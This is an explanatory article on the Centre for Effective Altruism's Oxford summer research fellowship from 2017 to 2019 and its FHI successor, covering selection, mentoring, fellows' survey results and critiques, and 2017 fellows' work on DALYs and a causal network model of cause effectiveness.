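# The Centre for Effective Altruism's Summer Research Fellowship in Oxford, 2017–2019

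## What the fellowship was and who ran it

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, ran a summer research fellowship at its Oxford office in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Each year it invited a small group of students and early-career researchers to spend between five and eight weeks working on questions about how to do the most good. By 2019 the research centred on the long-term future, including the risks from artificial intelligence. CEA stopped running the programme after that summer, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a university institute in Oxford, ran a successor in 2020.

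### The movement and its Oxford institutions

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research project whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports that movement. From 2017 to 2019 it had roughly twenty staff, who ran conferences, made grants, advised local groups and managed Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

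Two Oxford University institutes were close by. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied how to improve the long-term future. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, to find out which problems and actions deserve limited money and effort if the aim is to do the most good. This work is called global priorities research.

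Much of it leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *March 2019* (2019), a grant report from CEA's donation platform, EA Funds, defines longtermism more strongly, as the claim that the value of what we do today depends primarily on its effects on the very long-run future. CEA was more guarded in *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), calling work on the long-term future its "current best guess" about how best to help others and adding that there was a good chance it was wrong.

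CEA, FHI and GPI were separate organisations but overlapped in practice. CEA incubated GPI in 2016 and the first half of 2017, before GPI became part of the university, and moved its own policy work to FHI in 2017. All three shared an office. *CEA is Fundraising for 2019* includes in its budget a move to better premises that they could continue to share. This arrangement mattered to visiting students because they spent their summer at CEA in the same office as researchers from FHI and GPI.

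### CEA's research team in 2017

CEA began 2017, the year the first fellows arrived, with a Fundamentals Research Team that operated separately from the rest of the charity and produced new research on how to choose between causes. Its members wrote about diminishing returns, cause neutrality (roughly, choosing a problem for the good one can do there rather than out of prior attachment to it), the norms of the EA community, and why people should be especially wary of decisions that are hard to reverse.

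In May 2017 CEA merged this team with the rest of the organisation. Two people remained, Max Dalton and Stefan Schubert, with Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI as their adviser. From the middle of the year they spent more of their time communicating existing ideas that were unpublished or scattered across personal blogs. They published introductory profiles of causes such as animal welfare and global health, rewrote CEA's introduction to effective altruism, and collected transcripts of recent research on one page.

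CEA called the exploratory work "somewhat useful", but admitted in its 2017 review that "we were not able to reliably generate important new considerations". So explaining good ideas that few people had heard of seemed a better use of two researchers.

Even so, that same summer the team hosted several fellows and helped them produce original research. CEA judged this worthwhile because the fellows had produced useful research and had developed skills and understanding that would let them have a greater impact later. The first reason is slightly at odds with the admission that CEA's own researchers could not count on finding important new considerations. One would not expect students to find them in a few weeks, though research can be useful without being important in that sense. The second reason avoids this problem, because a fellow can learn a lot from a project that produces no useful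 results.

CEA gave no measurements to support either reason. It wrote this in December, a few months after the fellows had left, when it was too early to know much about their later impact. It also acknowledged in the same passage that the effects of research are generally difficult to evaluate. The verdict is best read as the impression of the people who had worked with the fellows.

### The three editions

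The format changed every year, and so did some of the people in charge. The table sets the three CEA editions beside FHI's successor.

| Year | Host | Length | Organisers | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CEA | Five weeks, by one fellow's account | CEA's research team hosted; no named director | "Several" |
| 2018 | CEA | Six weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2019 | CEA | Eight weeks | Max Daniel and Rose Hadshar | 11 |
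| 2020 | FHI | Six weeks, remote | Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch | 27 |

CEA wrote of hosting "several research fellows over the summer" of 2017, but did not give their number, the length of the fellowship or exact dates. It named Danae Arroyos-Calvera, Alex Barry, Denise Melchin and Emily Tench as examples. A note at the head of Tench's article on community norms, *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, gives a length of five weeks, though other fellows may have stayed for longer or shorter. CEA did not say who directed the programme. Tench's note thanks ten people for comments, with Schubert, Dalton and Cotton-Barratt first, which suggests that the research team and its adviser were closely involved in the work.

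In December 2017, CEA published plans for its research team in 2018 that included a series of introductory articles and a new online forum, but no second round of fellows. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, CEA's new chief operating officer, nevertheless announced a second round in the organisation's update of 1 March 2018. It was one half of a "Summer Internship Program", and the other half was internships in community building. CEA had already hosted leaders of local groups as interns at its Oxford office in 2017, so the new programme put two existing kinds of placement under one name.

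Hesketh-Rowe gave three reasons for running it. It would develop the skills of people in the EA community, and it would let promising people find out whether "direct work" suited them, meaning a job spent on the problems themselves rather than, say, earning money to donate. Interns also tended to do valuable work for CEA. These reasons seem to put more emphasis on the people and less on their research than the verdict on 2017 did, but the call was for community builders as well as researchers, so it could hardly have put research first.

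Applicants had until 25 March, and Harri Besceli was the contact for questions. It is unclear whether Besceli also ran the fellowship. The call does not give the length of the stay or the number of places, and CEA published little about either afterwards. Its letters to supporters that summer, *CEA update, July 2018* (2018), *CEA update, August 2018* (2018) and *CEA update, September 2018* (2018), cover conferences, hiring, grants and the new forum but do not mention the fellows.

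CEA's fundraising appeal at the end of the year lists its achievements in 2018, again without the fellowship. CEA had promised a full review of the year for early 2019, but on 30 April 2019 it added a note to the appeal explaining that a change of leadership had delayed the review and that it was no longer certain of publishing it that year. None of these documents gives the size of the 2018 cohort or the names of its organisers.

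The fellowship lasted six weeks, according to later organisers who used its length as a point of comparison. They recalled that the 2018 fellows had found this too short.

**2019.** Max Daniel, one of the 2018 fellows, co-directed the 2019 programme with Rose Hadshar. In October 2019 he commented at length on *My experience on a summer research programme* (2019) by Jaime Sevilla, one of that summer's fellows. He wrote that the 2019 edition differed in major ways from earlier ones, which different people had run. The two directors consulted staff who had been involved in previous years, and Daniel also asked the other 2018 fellows about their summer. Sevilla had also heard that the programme differed between years, and he warned readers not to assume that the next one would resemble his.

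Daniel and Hadshar took 11 fellows from about 90 applicants and lengthened the stay to eight weeks. These fellows also said the stay was too short, but the organisers considered the summer a success and doubted that another two weeks would have added much. They spent about 200 hours running the fellowship.

The 2019 call for applications is hard to find, and most of what is known about that year's fellowship comes from the people who took part in it or ran it. The main text of *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* covers conferences, local groups, the forum, community health, several grant programmes and the office move, but not the fellowship, even though it occupied two organisers and 11 fellows in CEA's own building. The omission suggests that CEA had come to see the fellowship as marginal to its work.

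### The handover to FHI

After the 2019 edition, CEA wanted to stop running the programme. It did not give an explicit reason in its published reviews, but the decision fits its stated goal for 2019, which was to begin narrowing its focus after several years of adding projects. By early 2020, CEA had stopped considering new applications to its EA Grants scheme and was planning to turn Giving What We Can into a separate organisation. Max Dalton, who had led the research team in the first summer, was by then CEA's executive director. The decision doesn't show that CEA thought the fellowship had failed, since a charity that wants to do fewer things will sometimes drop a programme that works, particularly if somebody else is willing to take it on.

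FHI was the obvious organisation to run the next fellowship. Hadshar had been project manager of its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme for researchers, since autumn 2018, so at least one of the two directors of CEA's last edition was already working on an FHI programme when it ran. In January or February 2020, she and Eliana Lorch decided to organise a summer fellowship at FHI.

FHI originally offered six to twelve places in Oxford, according to a short summary of the call by the Live Forever Club (2020), a website about longevity. That would have made the successor programme about the same size as CEA's last edition. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, Hadshar and Lorch moved the whole fellowship online. Neither had been excited about an online version at first, but it let them take more people because nobody needed a desk. About 300 people applied, roughly three times as many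 as the year before. The organisers interviewed around 50 and accepted 27, who worked from 13 July to 24 August.

Of the 27 fellows, 13 worked on AI governance, three on technical AI safety, four on biosecurity and two on policy. The other five worked on what the organisers called macrostrategy, broad questions about how to steer towards a good long-term future. The stated purpose had also become narrower and more openly longtermist than anything in CEA's 2018 call. The main goal was now to help young people do better things, from a longtermist perspective, than they would otherwise have done. Hadshar and Lorch expected most of the value to come from changes in fellows' career plans, the people they met and what they learned, rather than from finished research. They could therefore defend going back to six weeks, even though they granted that this is a little short for a research project.

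They judged that the 2020 programme had clearly done more good than harm but was not clearly an outstanding success. They thought CEA's 2019 edition had produced proportionally more obvious successes by the same stage. People in the smaller group may have received more attention each, or meeting in person may have helped, but with 11 people in one group and 27 in the other, the difference could also have been luck.

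FHI announced on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that it would not open applications for another round in 2021, and invited readers to sign up for news of a later one.

### Programmes with similar names

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran a separate summer scheme for academics in the same years. It is easy to confuse with the CEA fellowship because both brought young researchers to Oxford to work on how to do the most good. GPI's 2019 call for applications, *CFA*, invited doctoral students and early-career researchers in philosophy, economics and related fields to spend the university's summer term, from 28 April to 22 June, on a project of their own. Applicants had to send two or three academic references, including one from their doctoral supervisor, and GPI looked for people working at or above the level of a strong graduate student in a top-ranked programme. It paid for travel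 and accommodation. Sevilla, by contrast, applied to the CEA fellowship while finishing a bachelor's degree.

A third scheme came from inside CEA. *Announcing the new Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research* introduced a project that CEA was incubating to complement GPI, with a "global priorities fellowship" for graduate students in the humanities and social sciences. CEA's use of the word continued to change, and in Dalton's *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) "fellowships" meant courses of about eight weeks.

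## How fellows were chosen, mentored and paid, and how they judged it

Sevilla wrote the most detailed account of a summer as a CEA fellow, but he never names the programme. He ends with a list of "similar" programmes for readers to try, with the CEA Summer Research Fellowship first, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he had spent the summer somewhere else. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019), an academic paper from the same months, adds to the confusion by listing him as an "FHI summer research fellow".

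Sevilla's post describes the CEA fellowship, despite the FHI label. Max Daniel commented under the post that he and Rose Hadshar had co-directed the programme. He was replying partly to Denise Melchin, a 2017 fellow, who had called it the CEA Summer Fellowship, and he didn't correct her. He also gave survey answers from 11 fellows, the same number that Hadshar and Eliana Lorch later gave for CEA's 2019 edition. The director and year also match. The FHI label may come from the office that the two organisations shared, though Sevilla gives no reason for it.

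### Getting in

Applicants for 2019 sent a CV and a research proposal. The organisers used the proposal to see how applicants thought about research, and successful applicants could work on something else entirely. Sevilla, a student of mathematics and computer science, found writing a proposal a good test of whether he was suited to the work, and he recommended it even to people who expected to be rejected. He had applied to the fellowship at someone's suggestion after a similar programme turned him down.

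Those who passed the first round had a 20-minute interview. Sevilla, who was accepted, thought the interviewers wanted to know how far he shared the aims of effective altruism, how he did research without close direction, and whether he would fit the programme's culture. If he was right, the interview tested attitude and independence more than academic knowledge.

The 11 fellows in 2019 made up 12% of applicants. The share offered a place may have been slightly higher, since some people may have declined. In 2020 the figure was 9%. There are no comparable numbers for 2017 or 2018.

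Besides Sevilla, the 2019 group included students of biology, international relations, politics, philosophy and economics, and what he called generalist researchers, who worked on biology and nuclear risks.

### Eight weeks in the office

Most fellows spent their first weeks choosing a project, then worked on it in depth. They could ask their mentors for feedback on the choice, and the organisers imposed no major restrictions on it.

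When Sevilla had to pick a new project after his original proposal, he wrote down about 30 questions, mostly by reading other researchers' lists of open problems and looking for points on which he and his colleagues disagreed. He asked people in the office to comment, after which about 15 questions remained. He scored each as low, medium or high on eight criteria, such as how much the answer mattered, whether he could think of a way to find it, and whether the office was a good place to look. Six questions still excited him after that. He sketched a method for each, showed the sketches to other people and cut the list to three. He chose one of these when he noticed that he was already making progress on it. He later thought that eight criteria had been too many and that he should have started talking to people earlier.

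All this took him about two weeks, in between other work. That was a quarter of the 2019 stay and would have been a third of the six-week stay in 2018, which may be part of why the 2018 fellows found their summer too short.

Each fellow had a mentor, a more experienced researcher or research manager who advised on the project. At a weekly check-in, all the fellows reported on their work and took turns giving short talks. Sevilla also arranged to talk with his mentor for ten minutes every day, to ask for light advice and say what he planned to get done.

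Beyond that, the structure was loose. The organisers scheduled social events, and fellows could attend internal seminars and workshops, including one on writing by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Fellows could also run their own sessions. Sevilla ran a daily forecasting exercise and a workshop on prioritising research questions, and another fellow gave a workshop on doing research independently.

He also made heavy use of the office and the people in it, posting questions and drafts on the internal chat and booking rooms full of whiteboards where he and other researchers could work through things that confused them. He listed a toy gun fight among his highlights.

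Fellows did not have to finish anything, and some spent the summer exploring new directions and ended it with no written work. Sevilla wrote several short pieces on different subjects, which he thought was unusual, since the others mostly stayed with one topic.

### What changed after 2018

Daniel's own summer as a fellow, in 2018, had been lonelier, and he called it a mixed experience. He had enjoyed being left to think for himself and valued talking informally with staff of CEA, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. But he had often felt isolated, and he would have liked more supervision on one of his two projects.

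In its list of mistakes for 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admitted that its staff should in some cases have spent more time planning the fellows' projects, and should have done more to get fellows to share ideas and work together. It promised to assess carefully "whether and how" to run more research fellowships. It ran another the next summer, and at least one fellow still felt isolated.

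Daniel said he had deliberately tried to learn from this when he planned the 2019 edition. To address the isolation, he and Hadshar designed several activities to make the fellows more open and collaborative with one another, and gave them opportunities to introduce themselves and their projects to other staff in the office. They also paired every fellow with a mentor to address the lack of supervision. Fellows could still choose their projects freely, which was the part of his own summer that Daniel had liked.

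He was confident that he would have rated his 2018 summer well below how the 2019 fellows rated theirs. This is some evidence that the changes worked, since he saw both years up close, but he judged 2018 as a fellow and 2019 as a director, which are very different positions. His comment doesn't include the answers he got from the other 2018 fellows.

### The 2019 survey

Daniel's comment under Sevilla's post also gives the results of the organisers' survey of the fellows.

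| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How the fellowship compared with what they would have done otherwise (1–10) | Ten gave 9 or 10, one gave 8 |
| How strongly they would recommend the same programme to a friend with a similar background (1–10) | Nine gave 9 or 10, one gave 8, one gave 7 |
| Value of the mentoring | Seven "very valuable", three "valuable", one roughly neutral |
| Whether they would like their mentor to mentor other people | Ten said yes, nine of them as strongly as the scale allowed |
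| Whether the financial support was adequate (1–5) | Eight gave 4 or 5 |
| What happened to their savings | Unchanged for seven, fell for three |

These are very high marks. Hadshar and Lorch asked the 2020 fellows the first two questions in the same words, and the averages were 8.6 and 8.9. Daniel didn't give averages for 2019, but his figures show the range they must fall in. On the first question, the average must have been at least 8.9 (ten people giving 9 and one giving 8), so the 2019 group was happier with its choice of summer than the 2020 group. The pandemic had made many people's alternatives worse in 2020, which ought to have raised that year's score, so the gap is if anything a little more impressive. On recommending the programme to a friend, the 2019 average was between 8.7 and 9.5, so it could have been higher or lower than the 2020 average.

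The marks are probably generous, because the fellows were answering the people who had picked them, looked after them for two months and might soon be writing them references. Daniel expected to write one or two within weeks. Hadshar and Lorch later listed this kind of problem among their mistakes in 2020. They hadn't thought about how to draw out negative feedback, for instance by letting fellows answer anonymously or to someone other than the organisers, so they expected their results to be too positive. Daniel doesn't say whether the 2019 survey had any such safeguard.

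Another difficulty with the question about alternatives is that fellows had to compare the summer they remembered with one they could only imagine, such as a summer spent on a laboratory internship.

The survey is good evidence that the 2019 fellows enjoyed themselves and felt well looked after, and that none of them left bitter. It can't show whether they became better researchers or made better career choices. Daniel likewise said that the programme's value would depend on things like what the fellows went on to do. The less flattering answers, most of which were about money, are probably more reliable, because politeness tends to make answers more favourable.

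### The case for going elsewhere

Daniel was replying to two critics. On 25 September 2019, three days after Sevilla's post appeared, Siebe Rozendal congratulated Sevilla on his output but argued that a summer at an organisation outside the EA movement might be worth more. He thought established institutions could offer more dedicated training and supervision, while EA organisations were young and often ran these programmes without much experience. He added that an outside internship would give people a professional network beyond the movement, which mattered most for those with academic ambitions because EA research institutes couldn't support doctorates.

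He was thinking of people who wanted academic careers, people who were not in the top fifth at directing their own work, and people secure enough in their commitment to EA that a summer away wouldn't weaken it. He acknowledged that they would have less freedom elsewhere and fewer like-minded people around them. He also said he hadn't looked thoroughly for good programmes of this kind.

Melchin agreed with him and went further, calling the set-up of the CEA fellowship "a bit concerning". She said it offered little supervision and no pay, didn't routinely lead to job offers for the best fellows, and gave fellows little evidence of how they would do in careers outside EA organisations. She worried that students would give up something better because they expected the fellowship to advance their careers, when in most cases it wouldn't. She said all this had been true one or two years earlier,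 but she wasn't sure about the latest edition.

Two weeks later Daniel, the director, replied at length and agreed with much of this. He thought many people in the movement overestimated the value of working at EA organisations, and he partly blamed widely repeated messages about "direct work", which he believed people had oversimplified. He would strongly advise a friend who had considered only this fellowship for the summer to look outside the movement as well.

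On supervision, Daniel could point to the new mentoring scheme and the survey. He guessed that the 2019 fellows had received significantly more mentoring than a typical academic intern, but that only between one and four of them had received mentoring as good as the best 5% in academia. The organisers hadn't been able to find a mentor who knew the subject for every fellow. Daniel helped two of his own mentees contact outside experts, which led to several conversations, but he thought regular supervision by an expert would have been more valuable. He had also tried to give mentors guidance, with mixed success.

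He called a mentor with knowledge of the field a much "safer bet". But Hadshar and Lorch, the two organisers, decided after 2020 that subject expertise was nice to have but not essential. Eight fellows that year said that a mentor with more of it could have supported them better, but six of those eight still rated their mentoring as very valuable. The two views are compatible if non-experts can mentor well but it is harder to tell in advance which ones will.

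Daniel accepted that the organisers' inexperience was a drawback. His highest degree was a master's in an unrelated field, and he estimated that he had perhaps two years of relevant work experience. But he pointed out that Hadshar managed FHI's Research Scholars Programme, that they had taken advice from people who had run earlier editions, and that they both cared a lot about the result. Friends of his had done internships at established institutions, under people with decades of experience, and had been frustrated by dull work and poor planning, though he didn't claim this was typical. He advised finding out about the particular programme instead of judging it by the institution's age.

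Daniel replied that the 2019 summer fellows had been paid, except for a very small number whom the organisers could not pay for legal reasons. He didn't say how much they received. Melchin was describing earlier editions, so the two accounts can both be right, and Daniel didn't dispute hers.

He conceded that the pay was not generous enough. Eight of the 11 fellows had rated the adequacy of the support 4 or 5, and he thought that ideally all of them would have. He was more bothered that ten of the 11 had saved nothing over the summer or had ended it with less money than they started with. He didn't consider this catastrophic over eight weeks, but he took it as a sign that the fellowship was far less accessible than he would like to people without much money. The survey gave only a hint of the size of that problem, because it left out anyone who couldn't afford to apply.

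Melchin was right that the fellowship didn't lead to job offers by default, and Daniel said that he and Hadshar had never intended it to. He said this wasn't necessarily a fault. Many fellows were going back to university and couldn't have taken a job anyway. He also thought the fellows had been open with one another partly because nobody was grading them, and he doubted they would be as open in a programme designed to pick future staff. He saw room for both kinds of programme, provided organisers were honest about which they were running. He knew of no 2019 fellow who had expected a job offer, and said that if one had, he would consider it a severe mistake by the organisers.

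Daniel's answer was weakest on careers outside the movement. He agreed with Rozendal that an internship elsewhere would teach people more about other paths, but replied that it would teach them less about whether they would like to work at somewhere such as FHI. He said that which information was worth more depended on the person. That is fair, but it doesn't help a student who wants to impress an employer who has never heard of CEA. The references he mentioned were for jobs within the movement, and he doubted that such benefits alone would make the programme worthwhile.

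Melchin replied the next day, thanking him and writing that the organisers seemed to have put a lot of thought into improving on previous years, "and succeeded". She did not return to her individual points. She seems to have accepted that 2019 was better than the fellowship she had known, but not necessarily that a student should choose it over an internship elsewhere.

### Where the organisers thought the value lay

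Daniel and Hadshar spent about 200 hours on the 2019 edition, or 18 per fellow. The 2020 organisers spent about 280 hours, or ten per fellow. Neither figure includes mentors' time.

The organisers expected the main benefits of those hours to be something other than papers. Daniel thought one of the main benefits was helping people decide whether they wanted this sort of work at all, with less commitment than applying for a full-time job and finding out afterwards. He would have liked that chance himself, but he had to apply for FHI's two-year Research Scholars Programme before his 2018 fellowship began. The offer came early in the summer, before he could have learned much from trying out the work. Sevilla described a similar benefit. Eight weeks gave him enough time to immerse himself in a researcher's daily life, without losing much if he disliked it. He also left with a new career plan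 and a network of researchers he could ask for feedback.

Hadshar and Lorch, who took much the same view of the 2020 programme, tried to measure whether it gave fellows new contacts, one of the benefits they hoped for. The median fellow arrived knowing five people they would feel comfortable asking for advice who had thought about the long-term future for longer than they had, and left knowing six more. No such count exists for 2019, when the fellows were in the same building as many of the people they might want to meet.

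The fellowship aimed at better decisions, so putting someone off an option could count as a success. Daniel wrote that the 2019 fellowship had helped at least one fellow decide against accepting an offer from an EA organisation, and he ranked this among the summer's most tangible and valuable outcomes. It would not appear in a list of publications or jobs. Hadshar and Lorch later judged that 2019 had produced proportionally more clear successes than 2020 had by the same stage. This is also hard to check, because they did not say how many successes there were or what they had counted as one.

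## What the 2017 fellows produced

Most of the 2017 fellows' research is publicly available on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Between September and early December 2017, the fellows posted an article on measuring ill health, a model of the side effects of donations, and an essay on the norms altruists should follow. All three deal with effects that people tend to leave out when estimating how much good something does.

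### What a DALY leaves out

The Centre for Effective Altruism credits the article *What do DALYs capture?* (2017) to Danae Arroyos-Calvera. Health budgets are limited, so the people who set them have to compare programmes for different conditions, such as malaria and depression. Economists have two closely related units for this. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost.

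Researchers count DALYs by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, after multiplying the years of illness by a weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (as bad as death). Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* traces these weights to surveys around the world. The charity evaluator GiveWell used an older set of weights to calculate that one DALY could stand for a year lost to early death, 1.67 years of blindness (which implies a weight of about 0.6) or 5.24 significant episodes of malaria.

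The most popular way to get such numbers is the time trade-off. Researchers ask people how many years in full health (x) would be as good as a longer time (t) in some state of poor health, and value that state at x/t. Someone who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years of chronic pain gives chronic pain a value of 0.7, or a weight of 0.3.

Arroyos-Calvera argued that this makes mental illness look less bad than it is. When people imagine being ill, they focus on the most noticeable symptoms, which tend to be physical, and forget how well patients adapt. Many physical conditions trouble patients only when something reminds them of the condition, whereas depression occupies their attention all the time. EQ-5D, a questionnaire that many health agencies recommend, adds to the problem because only one of its five dimensions, which lumps anxiety and depression together, is explicitly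 about mental health.

The complaint about the questionnaire fits QALYs better than DALYs because, as a footnote to the article explains, QALYs rest on general dimensions of health, while DALYs rest on descriptions of specific diseases. The complaint about imagination applies to both. Later work gives the conclusion some support. Pinsent (2024), in *Does a DALY approach underrate the badness of mental illness?*, reviewed the literature, consulted more than a dozen experts and concluded that averting depression should count for 20–45% more than it does in the standard DALY figures.

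A commenter added that most surveys can't record states worse than death, which may include severe depression. Someone who thinks that eight healthy years followed by two years in a certain state would be exactly as good as dying now gives that state a value of −4. But the commenter cited a review by Tilling and colleagues (2010), which found that only 8% of time trade-off studies accept answers below zero. Researchers also usually rescale the negative answers so that none falls below −1.

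DALYs also leave out indirect effects. An untreated patient may infect other people, relatives may give up work to provide care, and a death causes grief. Arroyos-Calvera listed economic effects too, drawing on a 1993 World Bank report. Healthier people work and earn more, their children learn more at school, and families spend less on care. In parts of Sri Lanka, malaria control let people use land that the disease had kept them from using.

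These effects are larger where people depend on physical labour and have no savings. A person who goes blind in Niger may lose their livelihood, become malnourished and die early, while someone in Britain may have a few hard years and then manage fairly well. Both cases have the same disability weight, so DALYs understate the harm of disease in poor countries.

Other criticisms were about fairness. Adding up health gains leaves out who receives them, and when Oregon used this approach, it ranked capping 150 teeth above a life-saving appendectomy. DALYs gave the most weight to years lived around the age of 25 until a 2013 revision treated all ages alike. Economists also disagree about whether to count future health for less than present health. Without a discount, eradicating a disease for ever could justify any finite cost, but with a discount of only 1% a year, one day of Tutankhamun's life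 would have been worth more than the entire lives of everyone alive today. *Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (2026), a conference paper, lists unrepresentative weights and arbitrary choices about age among the continuing criticisms.

Little of this was new, and the article was meant as an overview. One commenter had made the mental health argument about a year earlier and thought it a pity that a fellow had spent time on it again. Arroyos-Calvera had read the earlier piece, found it persuasive and decided to look into the subject further.

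### The Causal Networks Model

Alex Barry and Denise Melchin spent their fellowship studying broader indirect effects. Giving cash to a poor family raises its income, but it may also lead to fewer births, more carbon emissions and more farmed animals. Barry and Melchin wanted to estimate the rough order of magnitude of such effects across the causes effective altruists commonly fund. Owen Cotton-Barratt had the original idea and Max Dalton developed it. The work took about 14 person-weeks, more than two people could do in a five-week stay like Emily Tench's.

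They began with a flowchart. Each box, or node, stands for a quantity, and an arrow joins two nodes if one affects the other. Some nodes are things donors can fund directly, such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets. Others are outcomes people care about for their own sake, such as QALYs, animal welfare, or the chance of an existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) before 2050. Nodes such as income per person in the poorest countries lie between the two.

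Every arrow then needs a number. Barry and Melchin measured changes in some nodes in units, which they called differentials. For example, $3 more for AMF means one more net. They measured changes in other nodes in percentages, which they called elasticities. If half of AMF's money came from effective altruists, 1% more effective altruists would mean 0.5% more money for AMF. An arrow can also link a percentage change to a change in units. AMF handed out roughly 12 million nets in 2016, so 1% more funding would mean about 120,000 more nets.

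Barry and Melchin explained the calculation in a technical guide, starting with a simple example. If a net costs $3 and every 600 nets save one life, then $1,800 saves one life. They put the direct effects in a matrix, M, which is a table with causes down the side and effects along the top.

| One more of… | AMF funding ($) | Nets | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF funding ($) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
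| Nets | 0 | 0 | 1/600 |
| Lives saved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A donation of $1,800 is the row vector v = (1800, 0, 0). Multiplying it by M follows each arrow one step and gives (0, 600, 0), which is 600 nets. Multiplying by M again gives (0, 0, 1), one life. Further multiplications give only zeros, because nothing in this example follows from saving a life. The total effect is the sum of all the steps, (1800, 600, 1).

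Dividing 1,800 by 1,800 directly would be quicker, but this method also works when there are dozens of nodes and some of them form loops. Suppose that 1% more spending on outreach makes the movement 0.5% larger, and that a movement 1% larger spends 1% more on outreach. If a donor raises outreach spending by 20%, the movement grows by 10%, which raises outreach spending by another 10%, which makes the movement grow by another 5%, and so on. Each increase is half the size of the one a round earlier, so the totals approach a limit. The movement ends up 20% larger (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) and outreach spending 40% higher (20 + 10 + 5 + …).

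Nobody has to add up the laps by hand, because there is a formula for the infinite sum:

v + vM + vM² + vM³ + … = v(I − M)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The formula holds only if every feedback loop decays, because if each lap added as much as the last, the total effect would grow without limit.

This method is neat, but it treats everything as linear, so ten million dollars always does exactly ten times as much as one million, although in reality returns diminish. It also calculates effects in 2050 from extra funding in 2017 without explicitly modelling the passage of time. Barry and Melchin knew that many of their inputs were guesses, so they published a spreadsheet in which users could change the most contentious ones.

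### What the model implied

Barry and Melchin reported their findings in a separate post. Their default inputs gave the following costs for one human QALY.

| Use of the money | Result for humans |
|---|---|
| Cash transfers through GiveDirectly | About $500 per QALY |
| Persuading people to eat less meat | $375 per QALY |
| Deworming | $16 per QALY |
| Research on meat alternatives | $4 per QALY |
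| Existential risk research | Just under $1 per QALY, by a rough sum in an endnote |
| Welfare reform for farmed animals | Loses one QALY per $100 |

Research on cultured meat (meat grown from cells) did well even with a small chance of success. Barry and Melchin reasoned that once cultured mince is as good as ordinary mince and cheaper, it could quickly take over much of the market, whereas campaigners have to win people over. The human benefit in the table comes from lower emissions. Whether having fewer farmed animals is good in itself depends on whether the animals' lives are worth living, which the pair found especially unclear for cows.

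Work on existential and other global catastrophic risks came out far ahead of everything else. The endnote gives the reasoning for research:

- The chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 is 7%, and 10,000 researchers working for ten years could halve it. Each of those 100,000 researcher-years therefore removes 0.000035 percentage points of risk.
- A researcher-year costs $50,000, so a dollar removes 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ percentage points.
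- Extinction would cost 175 billion QALYs, or 25 for each of seven billion people. A dollar therefore saves just over one QALY.

The sum leaves out the generations who would live after 2050. Barry and Melchin concluded that even people who care little about future generations could justify paying for this research if they believed it could reduce the risk enough.

A commenter thought a salary of $50,000 a year for each researcher was too low, perhaps by a factor of ten, because many researchers earn more than that before overheads, and because suitable people are so scarce that doubling the money doesn't double the amount of good research. The person who replied conceded that the salary was "definitely just eyeballed" and should be higher, but explained that it had been set low as a fudge, because one more researcher now would probably achieve far more than the average researcher would if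 there were 10,000. They added that even at $500,000 a year, a QALY would cost about $10, which doesn't significantly change the conclusion.

It does change the ranking, though. At $10 per QALY, existential risk research falls behind meat alternatives at $4 and is not far ahead of deworming at $16.

The post also gives two conflicting figures for how much risk a million dollars of research removes. The endnote's arithmetic gives about 0.0007 percentage points, but the list of default results gives 0.05, about 70 times as much. Halving the risk would cost $5 billion on the first figure and $70 million on the second. Barry and Melchin don't reconcile the figures in the post or in the discussion below it. The spreadsheet includes indirect routes that the endnote leaves out, but it is hard to see how these could account for a factor of 70.

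The choice between the two figures matters because at 0.05 points per million, a QALY would cost about 11 cents even after the tenfold rise in salaries, and existential risk research would easily keep its lead. Barry and Melchin warned readers that they had already found "a fair number of mistakes" in which numbers were wrong by a few orders of magnitude.

Both figures rest on the guess that 10,000 people could halve the risk in a decade, or on a more optimistic one. The EA Newsletter (2018) pointed readers to a rough model by Gregory Lewis, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Lewis assumed that spending a billion dollars every year this century would lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%, and arrived at a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life. That is roughly 10,000 times Barry and Melchin's figure. Neither assumption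 has much evidence behind it, and Barry and Melchin put the effect of research on risk first in their list of things to investigate.

### Hens and the climate

Barry and Melchin estimated how much a campaign for cage-free eggs would harm people by increasing greenhouse gas emissions. In 2016 the charity Mercy For Animals persuaded large companies to switch to cage-free eggs, which affected 80 million hens a year. Hens outside cages need more food, heating and land, so each egg causes about 15–25% more greenhouse gas. Barry and Melchin put the total at around 500,000 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and guessed that every 1,000 tonnes causes the loss of one human QALY before 2050. People would therefore lose about 500 QALYs for each year by which the campaign brought the change forward.

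The benefit to the hens is large enough that the campaign comes out as neutral or harmful only for someone who values a chicken's QALY at less than 1/20,000 of a human's.

Climate change has a large effect on these results, partly because the model treats it as an existential risk. Barry and Melchin defended that treatment in *Causal Network Model IV*. They took from the UN's climate panel a chance of about 10% that the world warms by six degrees or more by 2100 if emissions are middling to high. They thought it plausible that such warming would have more than a 20% chance of wrecking the global economy, after which civilisation might never recover. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives 2%, so a 5% chance of never recovering gives an existential risk of 0.1%, which they considered hard to go below.

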